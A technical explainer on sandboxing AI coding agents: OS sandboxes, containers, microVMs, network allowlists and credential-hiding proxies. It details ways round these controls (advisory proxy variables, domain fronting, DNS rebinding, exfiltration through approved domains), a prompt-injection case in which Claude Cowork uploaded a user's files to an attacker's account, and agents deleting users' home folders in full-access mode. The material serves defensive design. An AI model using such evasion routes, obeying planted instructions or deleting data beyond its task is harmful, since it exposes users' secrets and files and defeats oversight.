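The prototype's network block was much weaker. Windows Firewall could have stopped connections reliably, but setting it up generally requires administrator rights. Codex instead changed environment variables that many programs check before connecting. It set `HTTPS_PROXY` to `127.0.0.1:9`, so these programs would send their requests to a port on the same computer that would not forward them. Another variable made git fail immediately if it tried to connect over SSH, a common way to reach remote machines. Codex also put dummy versions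 of `ssh` and `scp` where the system would find them before the real ones.

If Ana's tests tried to download a package with `npm`, this block would probably stop them. But Wiesen calls it "advisory", because it worked only if programs followed the settings. A malicious script could ignore them and open a connection directly, and so could a harmless program with its own networking code.

OpenAI decided that this was too risky and stopped trying to avoid administrator rights. Even with those rights, it couldn't write a firewall rule that fitted the prototype, because Windows can't apply a rule to every process with `sandbox-write` on its token's list. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the programs it started, while a rule for `python.exe` would also block Ana's own Python scripts. A rule for Ana's account would cut off her browser. Blocking particular addresses or ports wouldn't help, because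 the aim was to stop one group of processes from connecting to anything.

The redesign runs commands under separate user accounts, which a firewall rule can target. During setup, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound access for the offline one. Codex chooses the account for each command based on whether the command may use the network. Each command still has a write-restricted token with the same three kinds of SID on its list, so the limits on writing remain. If Ana's tests run under the offline account, the rule blocks even a script that opens its own connection, but it doesn't affect her browser.

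Setup now needs an administrator's approval because it creates sandbox accounts and firewall rules. It also has to encrypt the accounts' passwords and store them where those accounts can't read them.

Windows normally stops one user from reading another's personal folder, so commands run under the new accounts couldn't have read much of what Ana can. Codex's setup therefore gives these accounts permission to read her personal folder and several system folders, working in the background because this can take a while. OpenAI chose this for compatibility with Ana's tools, but it lets the agent's commands read many of her secrets that Windows would otherwise have protected.

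Codex runs under Ana's account, and Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a process with a restricted token that belonged to a different account. OpenAI therefore added a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, which Codex starts under the sandbox account. The program then creates the restricted token and runs the command.

OpenAI keeps the older design for computers where company rules or other restrictions prevent the administrator setup, but describes it as weaker. An employee on a tightly managed laptop may therefore have only the advisory network block, unless the company's administrators approve the setup. By default, both designs also run commands on a private desktop, separate from the one that shows the user's windows.

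### Changes since May 2026

OpenAI updated its account of all three systems on 18 November in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026). The basic aim is still to let Codex work in the user's existing environment, within file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin presents the sandbox as one of several layers of protection, with the model's training as the foundation. The network proxy is now part of the sandbox, whereas the Windows design in May used proxy settings only to make connections fail. Users can also run other programs in the sandbox with the `codex sandbox` command, such as an MCP server, which gives an agent extra tools.

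In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers state what an agent's commands may do, and MXC turns this into limits that Windows enforces. MXC is open source.

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines MXC's code and finds that its default method on Windows builds on AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected. MXC gives each sandbox an AppContainer identity, and Windows Firewall can apply a rule to that identity. OpenAI couldn't do this with its synthetic SID. An AppContainer also starts with almost no access, so MXC can block the internet by not granting permission to use it. MXC therefore doesn't need a separate user account.

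OpenAI began adding MXC to Codex in September, according to a developer's change notes reproduced in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page on a site that tracks programmers' output. The developer calls the two earlier designs "legacy". Users who choose MXC don't see the old setup prompts, which removes the main drawback of the redesign. Another setting makes Codex prefer MXC whenever the computer supports it, but that setting was off by default when OpenAI added it on 22 September.

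OpenAI had reasons to be cautious. In June, Microsoft's documentation warned that nobody should yet treat MXC's profiles as security boundaries. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on a personal website, repeated the warning in August and added that developers couldn't yet use MXC on Windows to deny access to particular paths.

MXC also can't completely separate a command from other programs on the same computer. If it allows local connections, it allows them in both directions. Codex therefore permits local connections by default when it manages a command's network access through MXC, and it rejects a configuration that forbids them. Ana's tests could then reach a database running on her computer, even if they couldn't reach the internet.

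Speed seems to be a smaller concern. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running language models, uses bubblewrap, Seatbelt and MXC for its agent tools. It reports that sandboxing delays each tool call by 50 milliseconds on Linux, 110 on macOS and 164 on Windows. Ana would hardly notice these delays in a test run that takes several seconds.

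## How do containers and virtual machines isolate an agent?

In an operating-system sandbox, a command runs on the user's own file system and can usually read most of the disk. A container or virtual machine instead gives commands a separate file system that holds only what somebody has put there. If Ana's agent runs `npm test` in a container that holds `~/shop` and none of her other files, the tests can't read her SSH keys. They also can't use Node.js unless the container includes it.

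### The ladder of separation

An ordinary container is a group of processes that Linux separates from the rest using namespaces, which bubblewrap also uses. The container shares the host's kernel, which handles requests such as opening a file, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker out. Mistakes in the software that sets up the container can too. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted the security flaws that became public in the two years to May 2026. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, though a program in a container couldn't use all of them. runc, the software that starts Docker's containers, had four, all of which could let a program escape.

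gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host. Docker explains that gVisor's main component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file system, networking and memory management. The Sentry turns to the real kernel only when it must, and in a restricted form. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry and then find a kernel flaw within reach of the 84 system calls that the Sentry may make. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three public flaws in gVisor over the same two years, none of which allowed an escape. The drawbacks are speed and compatibility. Each intercepted call takes extra work, and the Sentry doesn't support everything that Linux does, so some programs may fail.

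A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor supplies simulated disks and network cards. An attacker who takes over everything inside the machine, including its kernel, still needs a flaw in the monitor or hypervisor to reach the host.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has a cut-down kernel and few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in microVMs with a monitor called Firecracker. Two Firecracker flaws that crossed the boundary to the host became public in 2026, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that neither amounted to a demonstrated takeover.

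A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer than a microVM does. Both rely on the same kind of hardware boundary, and the full machine's extra devices give an attacker more code to probe, so it isn't necessarily safer. But it can run almost any software, including a whole desktop.

Published start-up times come mostly from companies that sell sandboxes, and nobody measured them all on the same computer. Browserbase gives round figures of 50 milliseconds for a container and more than 5 seconds for a full virtual machine. Pillar Security gives about 90 milliseconds for containers from the sandbox provider Daytona and about 150 milliseconds for Firecracker microVMs from E2B, another provider. Northflank gives 125 to 300 milliseconds for microVMs, depending on the software. *Tracekit Box*, a paper about a Firecracker-based sandbox, gives a similar range.

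| Separation | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host | Start-up | Memory | Access to tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel or the container software | About 50 to 90 milliseconds | About 5 MiB extra | Whatever the container image includes |
| Container with gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a filter | Similar to a container | A container's, plus the Sentry | The same, except programs that need unsupported calls |
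| Small virtual machine | The monitor or hypervisor | About 125 to 300 milliseconds | About 0.5 GB set aside by default in two products | Whatever runs on its Linux system |
| Full virtual machine | The monitor or hypervisor, with more devices exposed | Seconds to minutes | 300 MiB or more extra | Almost any software, once installed |

The memory figures aren't directly comparable. Browserbase's figures for containers and full virtual machines describe overhead, while the half gigabyte that Andronchik and Lokhmakov saw E2B and Microsandbox allot to each machine includes room for the agent's work. The start-up delay matters less because one machine can serve a whole session, so Ana might wait a third of a second once rather than before every command.

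How a company configures its product can matter as much as the type of boundary. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for host information leaking into the sandbox. Daytona's container exposed 10 items, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. gVisor exposed two, and the three microVM products exposed one in total. Daytona also started its containers in privileged mode, which turns off the system call filter that Docker normally applies, so their boundary was weaker than Docker's default.

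On a Mac, an ordinary Linux container runs inside a virtual machine, because container software such as Docker Desktop has to supply a Linux kernel. A program that broke out of the container would still be inside that virtual machine. Prasakis argues that it's harder to rank Apple's Seatbelt against a microVM. A command under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces detailed rules on it, so the ranking depends on which attacks the user expects.

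### Temporary containers on vendors' servers

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own file system, which lasts only until the session ends. If Ana uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, Claude's script can read the file but can't reach her laptop.

This design protects Anthropic's servers and separates its customers from one another, so most of the work before launch was conventional security. Anthropic configured the network and set up authentication for its internal services. It focused its reviews on the software it had built around gVisor, because gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks by well-resourced adversaries. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer.

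OpenAI runs each Codex cloud task in a container it manages, with no access to the user's computer or unrelated data. The agent works on a real software project, so it needs more than a blank container. During the setup phase, for example, a token could be used to download a private package from Ana's employer. OpenAI removes any secrets after this phase, so the agent could then use the package without seeing the token.

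This order protects the token from the agent, but if one of the project's packages were malicious, its installation script could run during setup, while the token and a network connection were both available. OpenAI's security guide doesn't specify whether Codex cloud's containers share a kernel or have a layer like gVisor beneath them, so it's unclear how strongly they isolate the agent.

### Claude Cowork's local virtual machine

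Claude Cowork works on documents on the user's own computer, so it runs a Linux virtual machine there instead of keeping everything on Anthropic's servers. It uses Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The user selects a workspace folder, and Cowork mounts it in the virtual machine, along with the `.claude` folder. Mounting makes a folder on the host appear inside the virtual machine, so editing a file in it changes the original. Code in the virtual machine can't access any other files on the host.

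The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. An attacker who took over the virtual machine could steal only this token and the contents of the mounted folders.

A virtual machine can't protect a folder that the user has mounted with full access, so Cowork can mount folders as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. If a user mounts a folder of receipts as read and write without deletion, Claude can add a summary but can't delete the receipts, though it could presumably still overwrite them. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff mount.

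A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. If Cowork checked a path before following the link, a link in the receipts folder could pass the check and still lead to Ana's private documents. Cowork therefore has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside the machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control of the machine. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation.

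### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop out

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the harness's cycle of model queries and tool calls) also ran in the virtual machine. This gave it a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can cause that process to run a command unconfined. Cowork had no such process, so no part of it could exempt a command from confinement.

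Cowork originally ran both the agent loop and code execution in a virtual machine, so it stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can still reply after a crash and help the user find the fault.

Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach. That seems right for code that runs in the virtual machine. But the first version made it impossible for code to run anywhere else, while the new one relies on host software to send every piece of code to the right place.

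Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which provide extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit, tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and couldn't reach programs on the host, such as a database. On the host, they work like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

This second move may have reduced protection more than the first. An MCP server on the host can access files that the virtual machine hides from the agent, and the agent can send requests to that server. If Ana installed one that searched her whole home folder, the choice of mounted folders would no longer limit what Claude could read.

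### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) proposes a similar division for ordinary coding agents. The agent runs on the user's computer as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux machine. "External" means outside the agent, so the Linux machine can be a virtual one on the same laptop.

Willison's article, published in November by the software company Prime Radiant, introduced three prototypes. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. All three use the same protocols, so the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can each work with any of them.

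To use the first prototype, Ana would start the sandbox from `~/shop`. The sandbox boots a small Linux system and mounts the project folder at the same path as on her computer. In a second terminal, she would start Pi with its built-in tools turned off and give it the sandbox's address. When the model issues the command `npm test`, Pi passes it to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. The tests can change `~/shop`, but `~/shop-logs` isn't in the sandbox unless Ana mounts it too. The tests also have no network access unless she allows it.

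Turning off Pi's built-in tools is essential because the model could otherwise use Pi's normal shell tool to run a command directly on Ana's Mac, bypassing the sandbox.

Willison chose this arrangement so that the agent can't change itself or its immediate surroundings, and so that the boundary is easy to audit. He also wanted to make it safer to use smaller and cheaper models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick.

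The alternative is to put the whole agent in the sandbox. Willison notes that the cloud company Fly does this with its Sprites. According to Agentic Software Engineering, these are persistent Firecracker microVMs that users can restore to an earlier saved state.

Running everything inside a container or virtual machine also confines the harness. If Claude Code had run in a virtual machine, its early flaws would have let an untrusted project's code run only inside that machine. With an external sandbox, the harness runs on the host, so the code would have had all of Ana's rights. Running the agent inside also means that nobody has to redirect its tools one by one.

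An agent that runs inside the sandbox needs its login, settings and extensions there. In Prasakis's informal survey, 8 of 33 current and former sandbox users said setting everything up from scratch was difficult. The agent also has to contact its model, so the sandbox can't be completely offline unless the model runs there too. If the virtual machine fails, the agent fails too, as Anthropic found with Cowork.

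Developers can do something similar with a dev container, a container that holds a project's development tools. Anthropic provides one so that Claude Code can run unattended. OpenAI suggests dev containers for computers that can't run Codex's Linux sandbox. Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container, because the container can block kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI tells users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex in full-access mode. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

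An external sandbox suits Ana if she trusts the harness but not the commands that the model requests. If she often opens strangers' projects, which might attack the harness itself, she would be safer running the whole agent inside the sandbox.

### Four sandboxes that aren't tied to one agent

Users can also add a sandbox from another supplier. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a study from the security company Kudelski Security, compared four that provide different levels of isolation: nono, OpenShell, Microsandbox and Docker Sandboxes.

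| | nono | OpenShell | Microsandbox | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Landlock or Seatbelt | Container with Landlock and seccomp | Small virtual machine | Small virtual machine |
| Separate kernel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs on | macOS, Linux, and Windows through WSL2 | Computers with Docker | Linux with KVM, and Apple Silicon Macs | macOS, Windows, Linux and Docker's cloud |
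| Source code | Open | Open | Open | Proprietary |

nono is the closest to the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code. It doesn't have to boot another machine, and the agent can keep using the tools already on the computer. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a newer feature for a problem that virtual machines don't solve by themselves, which is that an agent can misuse any key it holds, however strong the walls around it. nono can give each tool call its own limited permissions instead of letting the agent keep broad ones for the whole session.

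NVIDIA's OpenShell starts an agent from a container image and adds Landlock rules for files and a seccomp filter for system calls (NVIDIA, *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent*, 2026). Installing it and starting Claude Code takes two commands. Vaughan's *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) explains that OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an administrator can change the network rules while the agent is working. OpenShell can also run on a remote Linux server, so a team could keep its agents off staff laptops.

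Microsandbox gives each sandbox its own microVM, which boots in under 100 milliseconds, according to its instructions for agents on skills.sh. By default, it deletes unnamed sandboxes when the user exits but keeps named ones. It allows connections to the public internet by default, whereas OpenShell blocks all outbound connections until the user permits them.

In one of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, Microsandbox exposed none of the 28 items of information about the host. But its virtual machine monitor has no filter on system calls, while Firecracker's is limited to 55, so an attacker who took over Microsandbox's monitor would face one fewer barrier. Its underlying engine, libkrun, had no publicly recorded flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not treat this as evidence of safety, because there was little sign that anyone had searched systematically.

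Docker Sandboxes also use microVMs. *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor because Firecracker doesn't run on macOS or Windows. The agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine and can install packages freely. It also gets a private copy of the Docker service, so it can run a database in a container if Ana's shop needs one. With an ordinary container, she would have to share her own Docker service with the agent or grant the container extra privileges, and either would weaken the boundary.

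By default, the agent edits the user's project directly. Docker's *Architecture* page describes a safer option called clone mode, which mounts the original project read-only and gives the agent a private copy. If the agent ruined Ana's code, she could discard the copy and keep her original. In both modes, the passwords for online services stay on the host, and the agent sees only placeholders, as in Copilot's local sandbox.

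In its April article, Docker said "There is no tradeoff" between isolation and speed, but gave no start-up times. In its documentation, however, Docker acknowledges that each sandbox has the overhead of a virtual machine and a separate Docker service. The sandboxes don't share downloaded images, so running several at once can also take up a lot of disk space. Since September, users have been able to run them on Docker's servers instead, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

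Docker Sandboxes seem to fit more easily into everyday work than Microsandbox. Prasakis tested both on a Mac for 23 features that make a sandbox practical, such as copying in files or opening a network port while the agent is running. Docker Sandboxes had 19 and Microsandbox had 12. The test covered whether each feature exists, not how easy it is to use. Prasakis chose the features and developed a competing product, SideKernel, which also scored 19. Microsandbox was at some disadvantage because it is mainly for developers who build sandboxes into their own software.

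In September, *AI Insight #5* from the German firm TNG Technology Consulting reported a test of nono, Claude Code's sandbox and two of TNG's own sandboxes against six kinds of attack. None stopped all six, but TNG judged each one better than no sandbox. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), the security engineer akingscote thinks a ready-made product may be enough for local coding agents. For riskier work, such as testing a model's hacking abilities, he prefers several layers, including gVisor, with monitoring throughout.

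## How is network access cut off and then partly restored?

A virtual machine can keep an agent away from most of Ana's files, but if the machine has an open internet connection, the agent can still send out everything inside the machine. Sandboxes therefore control network access separately from file access. Few products always block the network, because many programming tasks need a connection at some point.

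### What an agent needs and what it risks

Ana's online shop uses packages that other people wrote, and `npm install` downloads them from a registry, a public server that stores packages. The agent might also look up the documentation for a payment library, fetch a colleague's changes from GitHub, or call the payment company's test service to check that an order goes through. Ordinary work can involve many destinations. GitHub's recommended allowlist covers package registries for twelve programming languages, container images, web browsers for automated tests, and the authorities that confirm a website's certificate is valid.

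An open network connection makes mistakes harder to undo. Ana can usually recover a ruined file in `~/shop` from an earlier version in git. But if a command sends her database password to a stranger's server, she can't get back whatever the stranger copies before she changes it. Web pages and package descriptions can also contain planted instructions, and an agent is more likely to come across them if it reads more of the internet.

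### No network interface

The strictest method gives commands no network connection. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic shows how to start a Docker container with the option `--network none`. A program inside the container can't look up a domain name or connect directly to another machine, whatever the program's settings. A virtual machine without an external network interface works the same way.

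If the harness also runs inside the container, it still has to contact the model. The guide solves this with a Unix-domain socket connected to a proxy on the host. The proxy makes the network connections, so everything that leaves the container passes through one program that can check and record it.

Claude Code's local sandbox has a similar design. It uses a network namespace on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. OpenAI's Windows sandbox uses a firewall rule to keep commands offline.

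### Setup online, agent offline

A project that already has its packages on disk can often manage without the network. Codex cloud's two phases take advantage of this. Suppose the shop needs a private package from a registry that requires an access token. Ana writes a setup script that runs `npm install`, and saves the token as a secret in the environment's settings. As OpenAI describes the process, a task then goes through three steps:

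1. The setup script runs with full internet access. It can read the token, so it can download the private package along with the public ones.
2. OpenAI removes the token.
3. The agent starts work with internet access off. It can use the installed packages, edit the shop's code and run the tests.

The order matters because the agent is the part that might follow planted instructions. In OpenAI's example of a malicious bug report, the agent might still run the script, but the script's connection would fail. Even if Ana had turned internet access on, the script couldn't send the registry token, because OpenAI removed the token before the agent read the report.

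A setup script can weaken this protection by writing the token into `.npmrc`, npm's settings file. Removing the original secret presumably leaves that copy for the agent to read.

The two phases work best when Ana knows in advance what the task needs. If the agent needs another package halfway through, she has to add it to the setup script and run the task again, or allow the agent some internet access.

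Claude Code on the web also runs a setup script before the agent starts, but Anthropic applies the same network level to both. By default, a new environment allows package registries and other listed domains throughout. If Ana chose no network access, the script's downloads would fail too. To run the setup online and the agent offline, she would have to change the level by hand after the installation. The change takes effect in a running session within about a minute.

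Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar separation for sandboxes on the user's own computer. A sandbox's configuration can reserve some domains and credentials for installation. Before the agent launches, Docker's proxy stops adding credentials to requests for those domains.

### A proxy with an allowlist

If the agent needs a connection while it works, a proxy can check each destination against an allowlist. Claude Code's proxy runs on the user's computer, outside the sandbox. The harness directs programs to it with `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar environment variables, which `curl`, `npm`, and git over HTTPS follow.

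A program that ignores these variables has no other route out, unlike in OpenAI's Windows prototype, so its connection fails. This makes the limit much harder to evade, but it also stops harmless tools such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers from connecting, even to an approved host.

Small differences in how a user writes the list can change what it permits. In Codex, `example.com` matches only that exact name, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A denied domain stays blocked even if a broader rule allows it, and an empty list blocks everything. In restricted mode, the sandboxes OpenAI hosts for developers building their own agents accept only exact names. If a download redirects to another host, that host needs its own entry.

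In the local version of Codex, one setting gives commands network access and a separate one sends their traffic through the proxy. Turning on only the proxy leaves commands offline. If a user turns on network access but forgets the proxy, no allowlist applies and commands can connect anywhere.

An approved domain name can also lead somewhere unexpected, because whoever controls the domain chooses the numerical address it points to. They could choose the address of Ana's own computer or the internal address that cloud machines use to fetch their credentials. Claude Code's proxy looks up each approved name and refuses the connection if it leads only to addresses like these. Codex's proxy also refuses connections to private company networks unless the user makes an exception. An attacker might still change the address between the check and the connection, which is known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI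 says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Request methods, cached search and unrestricted access

OpenAI lets users restrict Codex cloud to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This restriction would stop the script in the malicious bug report, which sends data with a POST request.

An agent limited to GET requests can still leak data. An attacker could trick it into requesting a web address that ends with a stolen password, and then read the password in the server's logs. Restricting HTTP methods is therefore most useful when the allowlist already excludes servers that an attacker controls. The restriction also blocks harmless submissions, such as a comment on GitHub.

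An agent that only needs information may not have to contact websites itself. By default, Codex's web search returns text from a cache, an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, instead of opening the live page. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions, although an indexed page can still contain them. It should also prevent attackers from stealing data by getting the agent to include it in a web address, because the website's owner never receives the agent's request. However, the cache may lack the newest documentation.

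Search has its own setting, so Ana can leave it on while her commands stay offline. In full-access mode, Codex searches the live web by default.

Unrestricted access, which Codex cloud offers as an option, removes all these checks. The sandbox still protects files outside it, but a command can send any server anything it can read.

### Three requests under one policy

Suppose Ana sets a network policy for her agent that allows `registry.npmjs.org` and `api.github.com`, denies `pastebin.com`, where anyone can publish text, and requires her approval for any other domain. OpenAI uses the same pattern for its staff, with different approved domains.

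The agent runs `npm install` to add a package that generates invoices. npm sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy finds that name on the allowlist and opens the connection, and npm downloads the package through it.

The package's installation script tries to download an extra program from `files.example.net`. The script inherits the sandbox's limits from npm, so this request also has to go through the proxy. The domain is on neither list, so the proxy waits for Ana's decision.

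Some packages download extra programs like this, so the request doesn't prove an attack. But Ana has little to judge by except the domain's name and what the agent was doing. In Claude Code, she could allow the domain for the current session or permanently. If she had turned on the strict allowlist, the proxy would refuse the connection without asking her. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and a separate model reviews the list together with the command. Approval covers only that command.

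Later, the agent reads a bug report that contains a planted instruction. The agent follows the instruction, taking the payment service's secret key from the project's settings and sending it to `api.github.com` as the text of a public post. The proxy allows the connection because the domain is on the allowlist.

| Request | Host the proxy checks | Decision | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
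| Download the package | `registry.npmjs.org` | Allow | What the package will do |
| Download an extra program | `files.example.net` | Ask Ana | Whether the program is safe |
| Publish the secret key | `api.github.com` | Allow | The key, and who will be able to read it |

### Why a domain check can't judge purpose

The proxy would make the same decision if the agent were posting a useful comment on the bug report, because it can check only the host's name. When a program connects to an HTTPS site through a proxy, it asks the proxy to open a tunnel to the site's host, then encrypts everything it sends through the tunnel. The proxy can't read which page is requested, the request method or the contents.

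Even the host's name can be misleading, because many websites share servers. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of an approved site, then uses the encrypted connection to request a different site on the same servers. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could reach unapproved hosts this way.

Broad allowlist entries make data theft even easier. Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, probably because so many projects keep packages and other files there. Both cover storage services that anyone can rent, so an attacker could receive stolen files at an approved address.

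A proxy can inspect a request's contents if it decrypts the request and encrypts it again before forwarding it. This lets the proxy apply rules about particular actions as well as hosts. However, the programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, which complicates setup.

Anthropic's Claude Code on the web sends GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy. The proxy refuses API requests about repositories (projects stored on GitHub) that aren't part of the session, and it blocks attempts to delete a branch. When Anthropic introduced the service in October 2025, it said the proxy also checked that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch. Its current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and refers users to GitHub's own branch protection.

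Rules like these would probably stop Ana's agent from posting her key in a stranger's repository. But if her own repository were public, the agent could publish the key there in a comment, which would look like ordinary work. The proxy would have to recognise the key in the text to block the comment, and an attacker could have the agent encode the key first.

### How files left Claude Cowork

A flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork shows that data can be stolen through an approved address. Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's own service. But any customer with an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account, can also upload files to that address.

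In the attack Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

The virtual machine had worked as intended, since Claude had read only files the user had shared with it and connected only to an approved address. Anthropic notes that its established components, such as the hypervisor, proved dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed.

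Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to its service. Each Cowork virtual machine already had its own temporary session token. The proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers (extra information at the start of a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

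Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An attacker who gains full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain permits every function that a command can reach there, including ones the agent doesn't need. Ana may allow `api.github.com` so that her agent can read bug reports, but the same entry also lets it publish text. Anthropic's fix works only for its own service, because it can recognise the session's token there. The other domains on a user's list need their own checks.

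### Keys that the agent never sees

The attacker in the Cowork case supplied a key, but attackers may also want to steal the user's key. An agent that works with GitHub usually needs a token that proves it may act for Ana, and a command that can read the token can try to send it elsewhere. The placeholders in Copilot's local sandbox and Docker Sandboxes avoid this because a proxy adds the real token only after a request leaves the sandbox. Willison calls this credential replacement.

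In OpenAI's example for the sandboxes it hosts, a developer stores a GitHub token in a vault outside the sandbox and specifies that only `api.github.com` may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains a placeholder. The agent runs a `curl` command that puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, which normally carries a key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request, and GitHub returns the account's details. If the agent printed the variable or sent it to another server, it would reveal only the placeholder.

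In this arrangement, the sandbox has a list of hosts that commands can connect to, and the token has a separate list of hosts that the proxy may send it to. Ana could therefore let her agent read a documentation site without the proxy sending that site her GitHub token.

The proxy must be able to decrypt a request to change its contents. Claude Code's local proxy doesn't decrypt requests by default, so users who want credential replacement have to turn on an experimental setting. If they forget, the placeholder goes to the server unchanged and the login fails, but the real key doesn't leak. On macOS, Anthropic supports replacement for keys in environment variables but not for keys in files. If a user asks Claude Code to protect such a file, commands can't read it at all, so tools that need it to log in stop working.

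Some tasks require a calculation with the key itself, such as signing a message, so a placeholder would give the wrong result. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and let the agent request the operation through a tool. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requires signed requests, and Claude Code's proxy can recalculate the signatures with the real key, except for some types of request, including streaming uploads.

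A service might also send the key back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. When Docker inserts a user's custom secret into a request, it searches the response for the secret and masks it, including in several common encodings. Docker warns that this can miss some cases, such as when the service splits the secret across separate fields.

Hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If Ana's GitHub token could delete a repository, the agent might be able to delete one through the proxy without seeing the token. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup in which the proxy adds only credentials with restricted rights, and only for approved destinations. It also warns that a secrets manager, a service that stores keys securely, doesn't help if the developer copies the key into the sandbox, where any code the agent writes can read it.

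How a proxy adds the key can also affect attacks like the one on Cowork. For built-in services, Docker's proxy overwrites the authorization header, so it would probably replace an attacker's key with Ana's, and the stolen files would go to her account. A proxy that replaces only placeholders would presumably forward the attacker's key unchanged.

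## Which agent mishaps would these limits have prevented?

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 344 cases of damage involving AI agents between September 2023 and May 2026 for the data-security company Cyera. They classed 65 as deletions, mostly by coding agents that acted without asking for confirmation. Their categories don't separate deletions inside the workspace from those outside it, so the count can't show how many a sandbox would have stopped. Finding that out requires checking which command did the damage in each case.

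This section considers two limits separately: a workspace-only sandbox with the usual file policy, and a complete block on outbound access. A limit counts as effective if the damaging command would have failed under it. This assumes the user left the limit on and would have refused a request to go beyond it, which is generous in several cases. Many of the cases rest on one user's account, sometimes with a screenshot.

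### Deletions outside the workspace

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on his Mac before he could stop a command run by an AI agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given Codex a cleanup task in a highly autonomous mode, and Codex had started a second agent to review the work. The second agent got the value of `$HOME`, the location of the user's home folder, wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which permanently deletes that folder and everything in it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode.

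OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or the agent that reviews risky requests. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Deleting `$HOME` is harmless while it points to the temporary folder, but a new shell, for example, would normally start with `$HOME` set to the real folder again.

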